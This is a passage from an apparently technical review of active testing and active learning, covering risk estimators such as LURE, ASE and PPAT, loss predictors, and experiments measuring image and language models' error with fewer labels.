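Here ℓ_m is the loss on the m-th test drawn, and q_m is the probability that it had of coming up at that draw. A plain average of the a_m is unbiased but counts early tests too heavily. Even with random sampling, the first of 50 tests from a pool of 1,000 would get a weight of 1.049 and the last 0.951. The second step therefore combines the a_m unequally, so that a test's expected weight does not depend on its position. The result is the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE:

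R̂ = (1/M) Σ v_m ℓ_m, where v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

With random sampling, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), so the bracket is zero and every weight is 1. If the evaluator labels the whole pool, N − M is zero, so every weight is also 1. If the evaluator labels only one case, its weight is 1/(N q_1), the simple weight from before.

A wrong predictor can add a great deal of variance to LURE, but it adds no bias as long as every remaining test has a non-zero chance of being picked at each draw. In the example, an evaluator who draws without replacement still has about a 92% chance of missing all 20 overlooked tests. Retraining the predictor during the evaluation helps only with later draws, because each test's weight depends on its probability when the evaluator drew it, so a bad early weight stays in the estimate.

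### Filling in the unseen losses: ASE

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, drop the weights altogether. An *active surrogate estimator* (ASE) uses the surrogate π to predict the loss on every test in the pool and averages the predictions:

R̂ = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_y π(y|x_i) ℓ(f(x_i), y).

The labels are used only to train the surrogate. The evaluator labels some tests, retrains the surrogate on them and recomputes the average. Unlike a bad weight in LURE, a bad early prediction stops affecting the estimate once the surrogate improves. Label noise also matters less, because an accurate surrogate averages over it. With a perfect predictor, ASE would give 2.95% in the original example without any labels.

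The drawback is that the surrogate's average error, after errors in opposite directions cancel, becomes the bias of the estimate. With the 20 overlooked tests, ASE estimates 2.93% when the true value is 4.93%. If the surrogate stays fixed, more labels don't change the estimate, and every run gives the same figure, so the evaluator can't use variance between runs to spot the problem.

Retraining the surrogate could correct this, but only if the evaluator labels one of the overlooked tests. If the surrogate then learned to recognise the other 19, ASE's estimate would move close to the truth, whereas LURE's would jump by about 24 points. ASE's acquisition rule, XWED, is a disagreement score like that of Houlsby and colleagues, but it gives more weight to disagreements that involve a large loss. It always picks the highest-scoring test, so it will leave the overlooked tests until last if all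 versions of the surrogate are confident that they will pass.

In their 2022 paper, Kossen and colleagues split ASE's error into three parts, which arise because the pool is finite, the surrogate may be too simple to represent the true losses, and its training is imperfect. In an experiment where the target was trained without the digit seven, the first two parts together came to less than 0.04% of the error after one label, so the error depended almost entirely on how well the surrogate was trained. ASE and LURE both did poorly in that experiment when the surrogate was not retrained.

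### Correcting the predictions with labels: PPAT

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine predictions for the whole pool with LURE's weights. Their method, PPAT, uses a cheap *proxy* model to supply a provisional answer to every test. Comparing the target's outputs with these answers gives a provisional loss ℓ̃_i for each test and an average R̃ over the pool. The evaluator then labels M tests and computes

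R̂ = (1/M) Σ v_m [ℓ_m − λ(ℓ̃_m − R̃)].

The number λ sets how heavily the estimate relies on the proxy. At λ = 0 the formula is LURE. At λ = 1 with random sampling, it is R̃ plus the average of the true loss minus the provisional loss on the sampled tests. The term ℓ̃_i − R̃ averages to zero over the pool, so subtracting a multiple of it leaves the estimate unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the proxy's answers are useless.

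What a wrong proxy does change is the variance. Let C be the weighted average of the ℓ̃_m − R̃ in the sample. For a given way of drawing tests, the variance of PPAT is

Var(LURE) − 2λ Cov(LURE, C) + λ² Var(C).

With the best λ, the corrected estimate's variance is 1 − ρ² times that of LURE, where ρ is the correlation between LURE and C. A correlation of 0.8 would cut the variance to 36% of LURE's. If the true and provisional losses vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 reduces the variance when ρ is above 0.5 and increases it when ρ is below 0.5. For λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25. An evaluator can estimate the best λ from the labels as they arrive, but this introduces a bias that vanishes as the number of labels grows.

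PPAT also needs a different sampling rule, because the labels only have to measure the part of the loss that the proxy doesn't explain. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use a surrogate to choose tests with probability proportional to √E[(ℓ_i − λ(ℓ̃_i − R̃))²]. If the provisional losses were perfect and λ were 1, the quantity being squared would equal R for every test. Uniform sampling would then give the exact risk, whereas LURE would give it only if sampling were concentrated on the failures.

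In the 1,000-test example, using the predicted failure probabilities as provisional losses, with λ = 1 and draws with replacement, reduces the standard error only slightly, from 1.74 to 1.69 points. The predictions identify tests that are likely to fail, but most of the uncertainty is about which of those tests actually will. With the 20 overlooked tests, about 77% of runs miss all 20 and give an estimate of 2.9%, because the surrogate that chooses the tests makes the same mistake as the proxy. Drawing uniformly and using the predictions only for the correction would reduce the share of runs that miss all 20 to 36%, but the standard error would be 2.1 points when the predictor is right.

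Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for PPAT and LURE. They prove that the intervals become accurate as the number of labels grows, provided that every remaining test has a selection probability of at least β/N at every step, for some fixed β > 0. The example with the overlooked tests meets this condition under the square-root rule, with β of about 0.08. Yet at 500 labels, LURE's 95% interval would still exclude the true risk in about two runs out of five.

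## Experiments: choosing training data by predicted error

When the aim is to train a better model, the acquisition rule doesn't need importance weights and can select the inputs with the highest predicted losses. In experiments since 2019, this rule has often beaten random selection on image and speech tasks, most clearly where the target model's own probabilities predict its errors poorly. Results with language models are much more mixed.

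### A loss predictor attached to the target

Yoo and Kweon wanted a method that would work for any task, and they noted that every deep network trains on a single loss, whatever its task. Their small network takes as input feature maps, the grids of numbers that an image network computes at each stage, from several of the target's layers. For each layer, it averages each map over the whole image and compresses the averages to 128 numbers. It then joins the vectors from all these layers and computes the predicted loss from them. Making this network deeper or wider changed little.

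The target and the predictor train together on the same labelled examples. Yoo and Kweon tried the obvious way to train the predictor, minimising the squared difference between predicted and true loss, but it selected data less well than earlier methods did. The target's losses fall throughout training, so the predictor mostly followed the falling average instead of learning which inputs were harder.

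They therefore train the predictor on pairs of inputs. If input i has a higher true loss than input j, the predictor's own loss is

max(0, 1 − (ℓ̂_i − ℓ̂_j)),

where ℓ̂ is the predicted loss. This is zero once the prediction for the harder input is higher by at least 1. Suppose the true losses are 0.6 and 0.5. A predictor that outputs 0.54 and 0.56 is off by only 0.06 on each input, but it has the order wrong and incurs a loss of 1.02. A predictor that outputs 3 and 2 is far off on both and incurs no loss.

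A developer needs only the order to pick the examples with the highest losses. But the output is no longer in the same units as the target's loss, so an evaluator would have to rescale it against labelled examples before using it in the square-root sampling rule or comparing it with the self-estimate.

In each cycle, Yoo and Kweon label the 1,000 inputs with the highest predicted losses, add them to the training set and train again. The top 1,000 from a very large pool often overlap in content, so for two of their three tasks they choose from a random subset of the pool instead. In the hospital example, the 50 questions the target was most likely to fail were all about children's doses. In a random fifth of that pool, the top 50 would include about 12 questions on children's doses, 8 on rare diseases, 20 on which the experts split evenly and 10 routine ones. That batch is more varied, but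 the 20 questions on which the experts split evenly are useless for training.

### Results on images

The three tasks were naming the object in a small picture (the CIFAR-10 dataset), finding and naming all the objects in a photograph, and locating the joints of a person's body. Each experiment started with labels for 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. Yoo and Kweon compared their rule with random choice, with choosing the inputs whose predictions have the highest entropy, and with *core-set* selection, which picks inputs unlike those already labelled. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the entropy rule selects inputs by the self-estimate.

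*Learning to Rank for Active Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) repeated two of these tasks with a modified predictor and added two more. Li and colleagues train the predictor to order a whole list of inputs, by maximising the rank correlation between predicted and true losses. Ranks change in jumps, which rules out ordinary gradient training, so they use an auxiliary network trained to imitate sorting. Their predictor takes input only from the target's last block of layers. On CIFAR-10 its final rank correlation was 0.977, compared with 0.971 for the pairwise version, and the gap was wider in the early cycles.

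The table gives the final scores from both papers. Higher is better except in crowd counting, where the score is the average error in the number of people.

| Task | Random | Entropy | Core-set | Predicted loss, trained on pairs | Predicted loss, trained on lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects (2019) | 87.64 | 90.59 | 90.10 | 91.01 | – |
| Finding objects (2019) | 71.17 | 72.22 | 71.71 | 73.38 | – |
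| Locating joints (2019) | 78.62 | 78.99 | 79.85 | 80.46 | – |
| Naming objects (2020) | 87.72 | 90.64 | 89.47 | 90.45 | 90.95 |
| Male or female face (2020) | 90.67 | 92.25 | 91.02 | 91.11 | 91.76 |
| Locating joints (2020) | 67.41 | 67.08 | 68.53 | 68.27 | 69.37 |
| Counting a crowd (2020) | 11.28 | 15.04 | 10.98 | 10.73 | 10.43 |

Predicted loss beat random choice in every row. Its advantage over entropy depended on the task. The best loss predictor beat entropy by 0.42 and 0.31 points in two of the three classification rows and trailed it by 0.49 in the third, so the second model added almost nothing to the first model's own uncertainty estimate. In the other four rows it clearly beat entropy, which did worse than random choice in two of them.

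This happens even though losses are harder to predict outside classification. Yoo and Kweon's predictor correctly ranked 91% of pairs of test images by loss on CIFAR-10, but only about 70% when finding objects and 75% when locating joints (guessing would get 50%). The self-estimate is much weaker on those tasks. A network that locates joints outputs a heatmap for each joint and no class probabilities, so the researchers had to improvise an entropy from the heatmaps. That entropy had a correlation of 0.45 with the true loss, compared with 0.68 for the predicted loss.

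In Yoo and Kweon's design, the predictor's loss also trains the target for the first 120 of 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data. Its gradients push the target's features towards making the target's losses easier to rank, which is the opposite of optimising the target against the predictor. Li and colleagues blocked these gradients and still beat random choice on all four tasks, so the gain does not depend on this extra training.

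### Later comparisons

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Prediction*, applied the idea to speech recognition. They divided the predicted loss by the length of the recording, since the longest recordings would otherwise always come first. They also returned to training the predictor on the loss itself instead of on rankings. Training was unstable with squared error but worked well with an error measure that grows only linearly for large mistakes.

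Each round added a tenth of the training data. With 20% of an English dataset labelled, the word error rate was 23.2% for choosing by predicted loss, 28.6% for choosing at random and 27.5% for choosing the least confident transcriptions. At 50%, the three rates were 13.5%, 14.3% and 13.7%. Some of this gain may not come from selection, because the model with the attached predictor was already 4.5 points ahead of random choice in the first round. Two rival selection methods had identical error rates in that round, which suggests that no selection had yet taken place. The Chinese results are clearer evidence for selection, because the model with the predictor started slightly behind random choice but was ahead once 20% of the data was labelled, with a character error rate of 12.5% compared with 13.6%.

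An independent comparison was less favourable to Yoo and Kweon's method. In *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2022) reimplemented 19 methods and averaged each one's accuracy over the whole labelling budget. Yoo and Kweon's method scored 89.1% on handwritten digits, against 95.7% for random choice, and 56.4% on a larger set of handwritten characters, against 80.6% for random choice. On photographs of house numbers it scored highest of all the methods, with 87.4% against 81.1% for random choice, and it also beat random choice on chest X-rays.

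On the handwritten digits, the method had almost caught up with random choice by the end of the budget (97.3% against 97.4%), so its shortfall came early, when the predictor had few labels to learn from. On the house numbers, its final accuracy was 94.5%, higher than the 91.9% of a target trained in the ordinary way on every label in the pool. The attached network probably improved the training itself, since better selection is unlikely to explain that gap. Zhan and colleagues class the method among those that change how the target trains as well as which data it trains on.

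Simple uncertainty scores, such as entropy, were more dependable. On the standard image datasets they generally beat random choice by 1 to 3 points, and none was significantly better than the others. *Is margin all you need?* (2022) found something similar for tabular data, where the strongest baseline chose inputs on which the target's two most likely answers had nearly equal probabilities. It also cites an image study in which no method had a meaningful advantage over random choice once the targets were strongly regularised. *LPLgrad* (2024), a later variant of Yoo and Kweon's method that adds gradient information, reports gains on nearly all of its image datasets, but its developers ran that comparison themselves.

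### Reward models for language

A *reward model* scores a language model's outputs, and developers train it on people's comparisons of which of two texts is better. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether a disagreement score could reduce the number of comparisons needed. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new, randomly initialised final layer and trained each copy on a different random half of the data. They used the variance of the predictions across this *ensemble* of copies to estimate missing knowledge.

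The data were human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 training comparisons. At each step, the procedure drew 16 comparisons at random and labelled the one with the highest score, up to 4,096 in all. Gleave and Irving tried scoring by the ensemble's variance, by the uncertainty of the prediction, and by a rule that follows one randomly chosen ensemble member at a time. Over five runs, none was significantly better than random choice.

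A second experiment tested the estimates directly. The researchers trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth, so they knew exactly how noisy each label was. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities and measured how far each prediction was from the truth. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even the best ensemble's variance explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

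Gleave and Irving argue that choosing the most uncertain predictions failed because it favours comparisons on which people disagree. In this dataset, the noise from disagreement varied widely between comparisons and often hid the uncertainty caused by what the model had not learned. The ensemble was supposed to separate these two sources of uncertainty. They suspect it could not because its members all started from the same pretrained model and stayed so similar that they often made the same mistakes. They note that in an earlier study, a similar ensemble method reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks.

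The method of estimating uncertainty also matters. In the preference experiments of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), selection with an ensemble beat random choice with high statistical significance, but selection with dropout did not. Dropout is a substitute that takes less compute and works by switching off random parts of a single network.

### When pretraining helps

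Pretraining had the opposite effect in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022). The paper's selection rule uses no second model. It chooses for labeling the inputs on which the target gives its top answer the lowest probability, which amounts to ranking inputs by the self-estimate for pass-or-fail loss.

One dataset shows land birds and water birds, and in 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird. A target can do well on these using only the background, but it then fails on the test pictures, where half the backgrounds don't match. The rule picked far more of the rare mismatched pictures than random choice did. Training on its picks reached random choice's final accuracy with a fifth of the labels, and gave 11 points higher accuracy with the same number of labels. The reduction in labels was smaller on photographs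 from wildlife cameras (1.8 times fewer labels), on detecting people among trees and buildings (1.6) and on predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews (1.3).

When the researchers repeated the three image tasks with similar networks that had no pretraining, the rule gave no benefit or did harm. To find out why, they fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's internal features and found that the type of bird and the type of background were much easier to separate in the pretrained networks. A network that represents both features can be unsure about a picture in which they conflict. The gain also shrank as the researchers made mismatched pictures more common, because random choice then found enough of them.

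Pretraining on photographs did not help with tumour slides and satellite images, which look very different. On these, the rule did no better than random choice and sometimes worse. Pretraining is not always necessary, since Zhan and colleagues' target models gained from the same kind of rule without it, but with much larger labelling budgets on most datasets. Tamkin and colleagues used between about 100 and 1,500 labels, too few for a network to learn good features from scratch.

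### Language models in 2026

In *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization*, Ioannou, Passali and colleagues (2026) select training documents for models that write summaries. Their method finds the labelled documents with the highest losses, then looks for unlabelled documents with similar meanings, assuming these will also be hard. It does this without training a loss predictor. The losses are too low because the target model has already trained on the labelled documents, but the method uses only their order.

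With 150 labels, the method matched or beat the existing methods in most comparisons. It was also far quicker than rules that generate several summaries of every document to measure uncertainty. In the most extreme case, one selection round took 1.6 seconds instead of almost 18 minutes. When the researchers started from random labelled documents instead of those with the highest losses, performance fell clearly on one dataset and only slightly on the other two. Most of the benefit on those two must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as a filter for variety, without which it kept choosing near-duplicates. With budgets of up to 2,000 labels, random choice performed about as well, and in one set-up random choice reached 90% of full-data performance with fewer labels than any other method.

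These summarisers are small by current standards. Researchers working with more recent language models have mostly tested selecting pairs of answers for preference training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested only one selection rule, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The rule picks the prompts on which the model's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs of answers between which the model's implied preference is strongest. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did help with the weakest model, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed after training on random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs little steering and that its own answers are already informative enough.

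*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had much more success. Thirty models answer each prompt, and an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model predicts how good each answer is and how uncertain that prediction is. Another language model then compares two of the answers. Models trained on the resulting data did as well as or better than models trained on standard datasets, with as few as a sixth as many comparisons.

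The best rules in that study chose pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and they beat a rule that chose the most uncertain pairs. This is nearly the opposite of selecting by predicted error, because a wide gap means that predicted error on the comparison is low. Such pairs have less noisy labels and show the model a clear contrast between good and bad. Oh and colleagues' rule also selects for wide gaps, but all its candidates come from the model in training. Thirty models of different sizes probably produce a much wider range of quality.

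### What separates the successes from the failures

A predictor's ranking of inputs helps only as far as it improves on the ranking the target model already provides. On CIFAR-10, the loss predictor ranked images very well but hardly improved on entropy, while a much less accurate predictor was useful for locating joints. Before committing a budget, a developer can check for an improvement by comparing how well the predicted loss and the target's self-estimate rank a few hundred labelled inputs that the target has not trained on. This check is similar to the multicalibration audit, except that it tests only the order of the predictions.

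Even a perfect ranking by loss can select the wrong inputs if the labels are noisy. The standard image datasets have fairly clean labels, so a high loss there usually means the target has something to learn. In Gleave and Irving's data, the same reward model trained on all 92,858 comparisons agreed with the human choice only about 62% of the time. The human choices on many of the hardest comparisons were probably close to random. Tamkin and colleagues warn that their method needs labels with little noise.

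Redundancy is a separate problem that grows with batch size. Yoo and Kweon's random subsets and Ioannou and colleagues' filter address it. Redundancy is unlikely to explain Gleave and Irving's result, because they chose one comparison at a time from a fresh random set of 16.

Pretraining improves the features that determine a single model's confidence, but it can also make the members of an ensemble so similar that comparing them doesn't reveal their mistakes. That may be why pretraining helped Tamkin and colleagues but hindered Gleave and Irving. It also makes random selection harder to beat, since a pretrained model may learn a task well from a few random examples.

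The benefit of selection also depends on the labeling budget. A predictor trained on very few labels can be worse than no predictor, as happened with the handwritten digits, and with enough labels a random sample covers most of what the target needs. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) lists small starting sets, large batches and changes in the data as conditions in which selection can do worse than random choice, and calls the lack of a random baseline a critical flaw in any comparison. The safest course for a developer is to label a small random set first and continue with predicted losses only if they beat both random choice and the self-estimate in a trial on that task.

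## Experiments: measuring a fixed model's error with fewer labels

Choosing tests with a predictor usually gives a more accurate estimate of a fixed model's risk than choosing them at random. This reduced the number of labels needed by up to three quarters for image classifiers in 2021, and typically by about a third for language models in 2025. In the language model experiments, random choice often did as well or better when the target was stronger than the surrogate.

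Nearly all of these experiments follow the same design. The researchers take a dataset with known labels, hide them, reveal the few that the method selects, and compare the resulting estimate with the risk computed from a full set of labels. They repeat this many times and report the typical squared error. Under random sampling, the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so cutting it by a third is equivalent to having about 50% more labels.

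Without a full set of labels, an evaluator with new questions cannot check whether the method works in their case. A language model used as a surrogate may also have seen the answers to public test questions during training, which would make its predictions look better than they would be on new questions. The targets in these experiments did not change in response to the tests, so we cannot infer from the results how well the methods would work on a target optimised against the predictor.

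### Image models

In 2021, Kossen and colleagues tried active testing on networks trained on 50,000 images. The surrogate was an ensemble of similar networks, trained once on the same images and never updated with test labels. Active testing estimated the networks' error as accurately as random choice did, using about a quarter of the labels on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and about half on CIFAR-100.

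Experiments on what makes a good surrogate used targets trained on only 250 images. Using the target as its own surrogate beat choosing test cases at random when the target was a Bayesian network, which is designed to give trustworthy uncertainties, but did worse than random when it was an ordinary network. The best surrogate for the ordinary network was a random forest, a much simpler model that averages many decision trees. The forest was useful because it made different mistakes from the network, not because it was more accurate.

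The result was the same with the larger training sets. An ordinary network assigns such high confidence to some of its wrong answers that its estimate of its own error is too low by orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble detected most of these mistakes, which matter most to the weighted estimate. Five 18-layer networks also made a better surrogate than one 50-layer network, so variety helped more than size.

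In 2022, Kossen and colleagues compared LURE, which weights the observed losses, with ASE, which uses the surrogate's prediction for every loss. On the same three image datasets, ASE was much more accurate than LURE with up to 50 labels, even though ASE used none of those labels because its surrogate was fixed. ASE did well because the surrogate had already learned from 40,000 labelled images from the same source as the test images.

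With a regularly retrained surrogate, ASE's estimates also had the lowest error when the target model was trained without any sevens. ASE's acquisition rule, XWED, picked many sevens at first and then moved on to other digits. Sampling by expected loss kept picking almost only sevens, so the surrogate stopped improving on other digits. LURE beat random sampling only when it sampled by expected loss, and a single ambiguous or mislabelled digit could sharply increase its error.

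The ensembles did no better than random choice in segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of an image to a class. In *MetaAT*, Su, Li and colleagues tested four segmentation models on four datasets, labelling at most 5% of the images. On average, the estimates were off by 13.5% of the true risk when images were chosen at random, 14.2% with LURE and an ensemble, and 16.0% with ASE. One likely reason is that the members of the ensemble were too alike.

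Su and colleagues reduced the error to 8.2% by combining LURE with a network trained directly on the target's losses. This error predictor takes the image, the target's output and the entropy of that output. It also predicts losses for small patches, so annotators do not have to label whole images. On one dataset, getting the average error below 10% required at least 2.5% of the labels when annotators labeled whole images, but less than 0.02% when they labeled patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

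### Language models as surrogates

Repeatedly retraining a surrogate is impractical when it has billions of parameters. Berrada and colleagues therefore gave each surrogate 50 labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it. Their main models were Llama-2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters and Gemma-3 with 4 billion, all small or old by current standards. Each served as both target and surrogate. As targets, the models received either an instruction alone or the same 50 examples as the surrogate.

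Four of the tasks involved classifying sentences: film reviews as positive or negative, sentences as subjective or objective, financial news as positive, negative or neutral, and posts from a white-supremacist forum as hateful or not. The fifth was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, where the prompt contained only 5 examples. The pools contained 2,200 to 10,000 inputs, and the loss was the negative logarithm of the target's probability for the correct label.

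LURE had a median squared error 32% lower than random sampling on the four sentence tasks, with Llama models as targets and surrogates and budgets of up to 400 labels. The result differed greatly between weak and strong targets. The table shows the squared error after 100 labels divided by that of random sampling, for the two Llama targets with examples in their prompts. Values below 1 are better than random.

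| Task | 7B target, 7B surrogate | 7B target, Gemma surrogate | 7B target, 70B surrogate | 70B target, 7B surrogate | 70B target, Gemma surrogate | 70B target, 70B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| Subjective or objective | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Financial news | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Hate speech | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.14 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
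| MMLU | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0.83 | 1.10 |

For the 7B target, every surrogate beat random sampling on every task, and the 70B surrogate was always the best. For the 70B target, 7 of the 15 combinations were no better than random sampling. This matters because evaluators often want to measure the newest and strongest models, which may have no stronger surrogate.

A surrogate that is the same model as the target, with the same prompt, can only supply the self-estimate. The self-estimate alone still beat random sampling on all five tasks for the 7B target and on three for the 70B target. Gemma was the smallest of the three surrogates but came from a different model family. At this budget, sampling with Gemma was never more than 2% worse than random sampling. With 400 labels, however, its error for the 70B target on film reviews was a third higher than random sampling's.

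The failures occurred partly because some surrogates predicted the real losses poorly. The 7B model's predictions of the 70B model's losses on subjective and objective sentences had a correlation of −0.03 with the real losses, so they were useless. On MMLU, the 7B surrogate answered only 42% of the questions correctly, and using it for the 70B target raised the squared error by 17% to 40%, depending on the budget. Berrada and colleagues call such failures graceful, and they are mild compared with the 78% increase on film reviews.

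Wrong labels caused that 78% increase. Berrada and colleagues found that 67% of the 136 reviews on which the 70B target had a loss above 3 were mislabelled. After they removed all 136 from the pool of 10,000, active testing beat random sampling again. The target and the surrogate were both confident about these reviews, so the rule seldom selected one, but when it did, a large loss received a large weight. An evaluator could not remove such reviews in advance without knowing their labels. Deleting them all afterwards would be a mistake, because about a third had correct labels and were real errors by the target.

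The sampling rule probably made the problem worse. Berrada and colleagues sampled in proportion to the expected loss, whereas the best rule uses the square root of the expected squared loss. Suppose the target and the surrogate both give one of two labels a probability of 99%. The expected loss is 0.056, compared with 0.69 for an input at even odds, so their rule selects the confident input about a twelfth as often. (A floor kept every input's probability at or above a tenth of its value under random sampling.) Under the square-root rule, the corresponding values are 0.46 and 0.69, so the confident input would be selected about two-thirds as often and have a much smaller weight.

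With these surrogates, which learned from only 50 labels, ASE did much worse than LURE except on hate speech with the 70B target. ASE had done better than LURE in 2022, when the surrogate learned from 40,000 labels.

Berrada and colleagues also selected tests for the 70B target without running it, using the entropy of the 7B surrogate's predictions, and found this surprisingly effective. With a budget of 400 from a pool of 10,000, the target has to run on only 4% of the inputs. In a related experiment, the labels were already known and the aim was only to run the target less often. Selecting by the surrogate's actual loss beat random selection on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

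An evaluator who runs active testing once also needs to know how far off the estimate might be. Berrada and colleagues resample the weighted losses 1,000 times and use the variance of the resampled averages to estimate the squared error. They then compute an approximate 95% interval for the squared error, rather than for the risk itself. The interval contained the true squared error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most settings with at least 100 labels.

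Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object that the resampling treats the losses as independent even though each selection depends on the earlier ones, so the intervals have no theoretical guarantee. Resampling also cannot reveal a group of failures that the sample missed, so the estimated error can be too small.

### Combining a proxy with active testing

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested their method, PPAT, which uses a proxy's answers for the whole pool to correct LURE's estimate. They used four regression datasets and several image datasets, with 500 labels and 1,000 trials per method. For the image datasets, the target models were linear classifiers built on features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, and the proxy was a larger version of CLIP.

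On CIFAR-10, PPAT's median squared error was 8% to 13% of random sampling's, depending on how heavily it relied on the proxy. LURE and ASE both had about twice the error of random sampling. On a regression dataset about metabolic pathways, LURE had 3% of the error of random sampling, and PPAT had 1% to 3%. ASE's error was almost 80 times that of random sampling because its surrogate, a linear model, fitted the data badly. Replacing the linear model with a random forest greatly reduced ASE's error.

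LURE's poor result on CIFAR-10 contrasts with the fourfold reduction in labels that Kossen and colleagues found on the same dataset in 2021. The two studies used different targets and different surrogates. Kossen and colleagues used an ensemble of full image networks as the surrogate, while Ashouritaklimi and colleagues used one small network on top of CLIP features. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues think their surrogate tracked the true losses poorly, which gave LURE unsuitable weights.

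Much of PPAT's benefit does not depend on active selection. In an experiment on four datasets, drawing tests at random and using the proxy only to correct the estimate gave a lower estimation error than both LURE and plain random sampling. PPAT's sampling rule reduced the error further, but random draws are less likely to miss failures that the predictor overlooks.

PPAT's confidence intervals, which are for the risk itself, were also more reliable. On CIFAR-10, intervals meant to contain the true risk 90% of the time did so in 89% to 90% of trials with PPAT but only 68% with LURE. None of the target models was a language model, so it is not yet known whether a proxy would help as much with one.

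### Questions without fixed classes

Most of the methods above assume that every input has the same possible labels. In a multiple-choice exam, "B" means something different in each question, which makes a model's uncertainty hard to compare between questions. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns each question into a true-or-false statement. A language model writes the statement using the target's second most likely answer, and the target then judges whether it is true. The target was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the questions came from two medical datasets, PubMedQA and MedQA, and a school science test, ARC.

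Their best rule scores a statement by

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the target gives to "true". They sampled statements according to these scores and used LURE's weights. Averaged over the three datasets and over budgets from 5% to 50% of the pool, the squared error was about 40% lower than with random sampling. Sampling by entropy was 88% worse than random on the same measure. Without the rewording, all of the rules they tried on PubMedQA did worse than random sampling.

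Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe the best rule as giving less weight to deceptively confident answers, but the printed formula gives confident answers higher scores. The score rises from 0.69 at even odds to 2.3 when the target model is 99% sure, while entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06. If the selection probabilities are proportional to the scores, a confident mistake never has a tiny chance of selection, so it never gets a huge weight in the error estimate. That may explain why this rule did better than entropy.

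The size of the gain is uncertain because each figure is an average over only ten runs, and an average of ten squared errors has a standard error of roughly 45% of its value. The improvements on MedQA and ARC, about 33% each, could easily be due to chance. The experiments also appear to estimate the target's risk on the reworded statements rather than the original questions, and its accuracy on the two differed by 3 to 6 percentage points.

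In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) address tasks in which the model generates its answer. They divide the pool into groups by semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. They get this measure from surrogates. Neyman allocation then gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its losses, as the hospital in the first example did with its fifty labels for measuring.

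Across several language and multimodal benchmarks, Liu and colleagues reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling and saved 22.9% of the labelling budget on average. The results were close to those of an ideal allocation based on the true standard deviations, so better predictions of the spread within each group would add little. A larger saving would probably require a better way of forming the groups.

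### Testing a model during training

Developers also want to measure a model's risk while they are still training it. The target's errors change between training rounds, so tests chosen for an earlier version may be poorly suited to the current one. *Actively Testing Your Model While It Learns* (Yu, Shi and Yu, 2023) studied this problem with image classifiers. In each of 20 rounds, the target trained on 500 newly labelled images, and the evaluator then labelled 100 test images selected for the current version.

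Their method estimates the current risk by running the latest version of the target on all the test images collected so far. It weights each image by its probability of selection in the round it was chosen, then combines the rounds, giving more weight to rounds with a lower estimated variance. After 20 rounds, the squared error was 0.0013 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.0030 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.0062 on CIFAR-10. Versions of LURE and ASE adapted to a changing target had errors 2 to 7 times as high, partly because their surrogates were trained on few labels.

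The main image experiments did not compare the method with random testing, which might have done better. The method had used 2,000 test labels by the last round. If the losses had a standard deviation of about 1, an estimate from a random sample of that size would have an expected squared error of about 0.0005.

Yu and colleagues also tried moving half of the test images from each round into the training set. The target then changed partly in response to its test results, but the training only reduced its loss on those images and did not reward it for misleading the evaluator. Its final risk fell from 0.22 to 0.19 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.51 on Fashion-MNIST. The risk estimate became less accurate, because images that the target has trained on can no longer serve as tests. On MNIST, the estimate's squared error was 0.0169 instead of 0.0008 after eight rounds, and 0.0019 instead of 0.0013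 after the last round. On CIFAR-10, moving 83% of the test images instead of half made the final squared error more than nine times as large and did not improve the target.

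## Experiments: searching for rare failures

Error predictors trained on less reliable agents have found failures of very reliable ones hundreds or thousands of times faster than random testing. But finding one failure is much easier than finding most of them, and the gains are far smaller when researchers measure the share of failures found.

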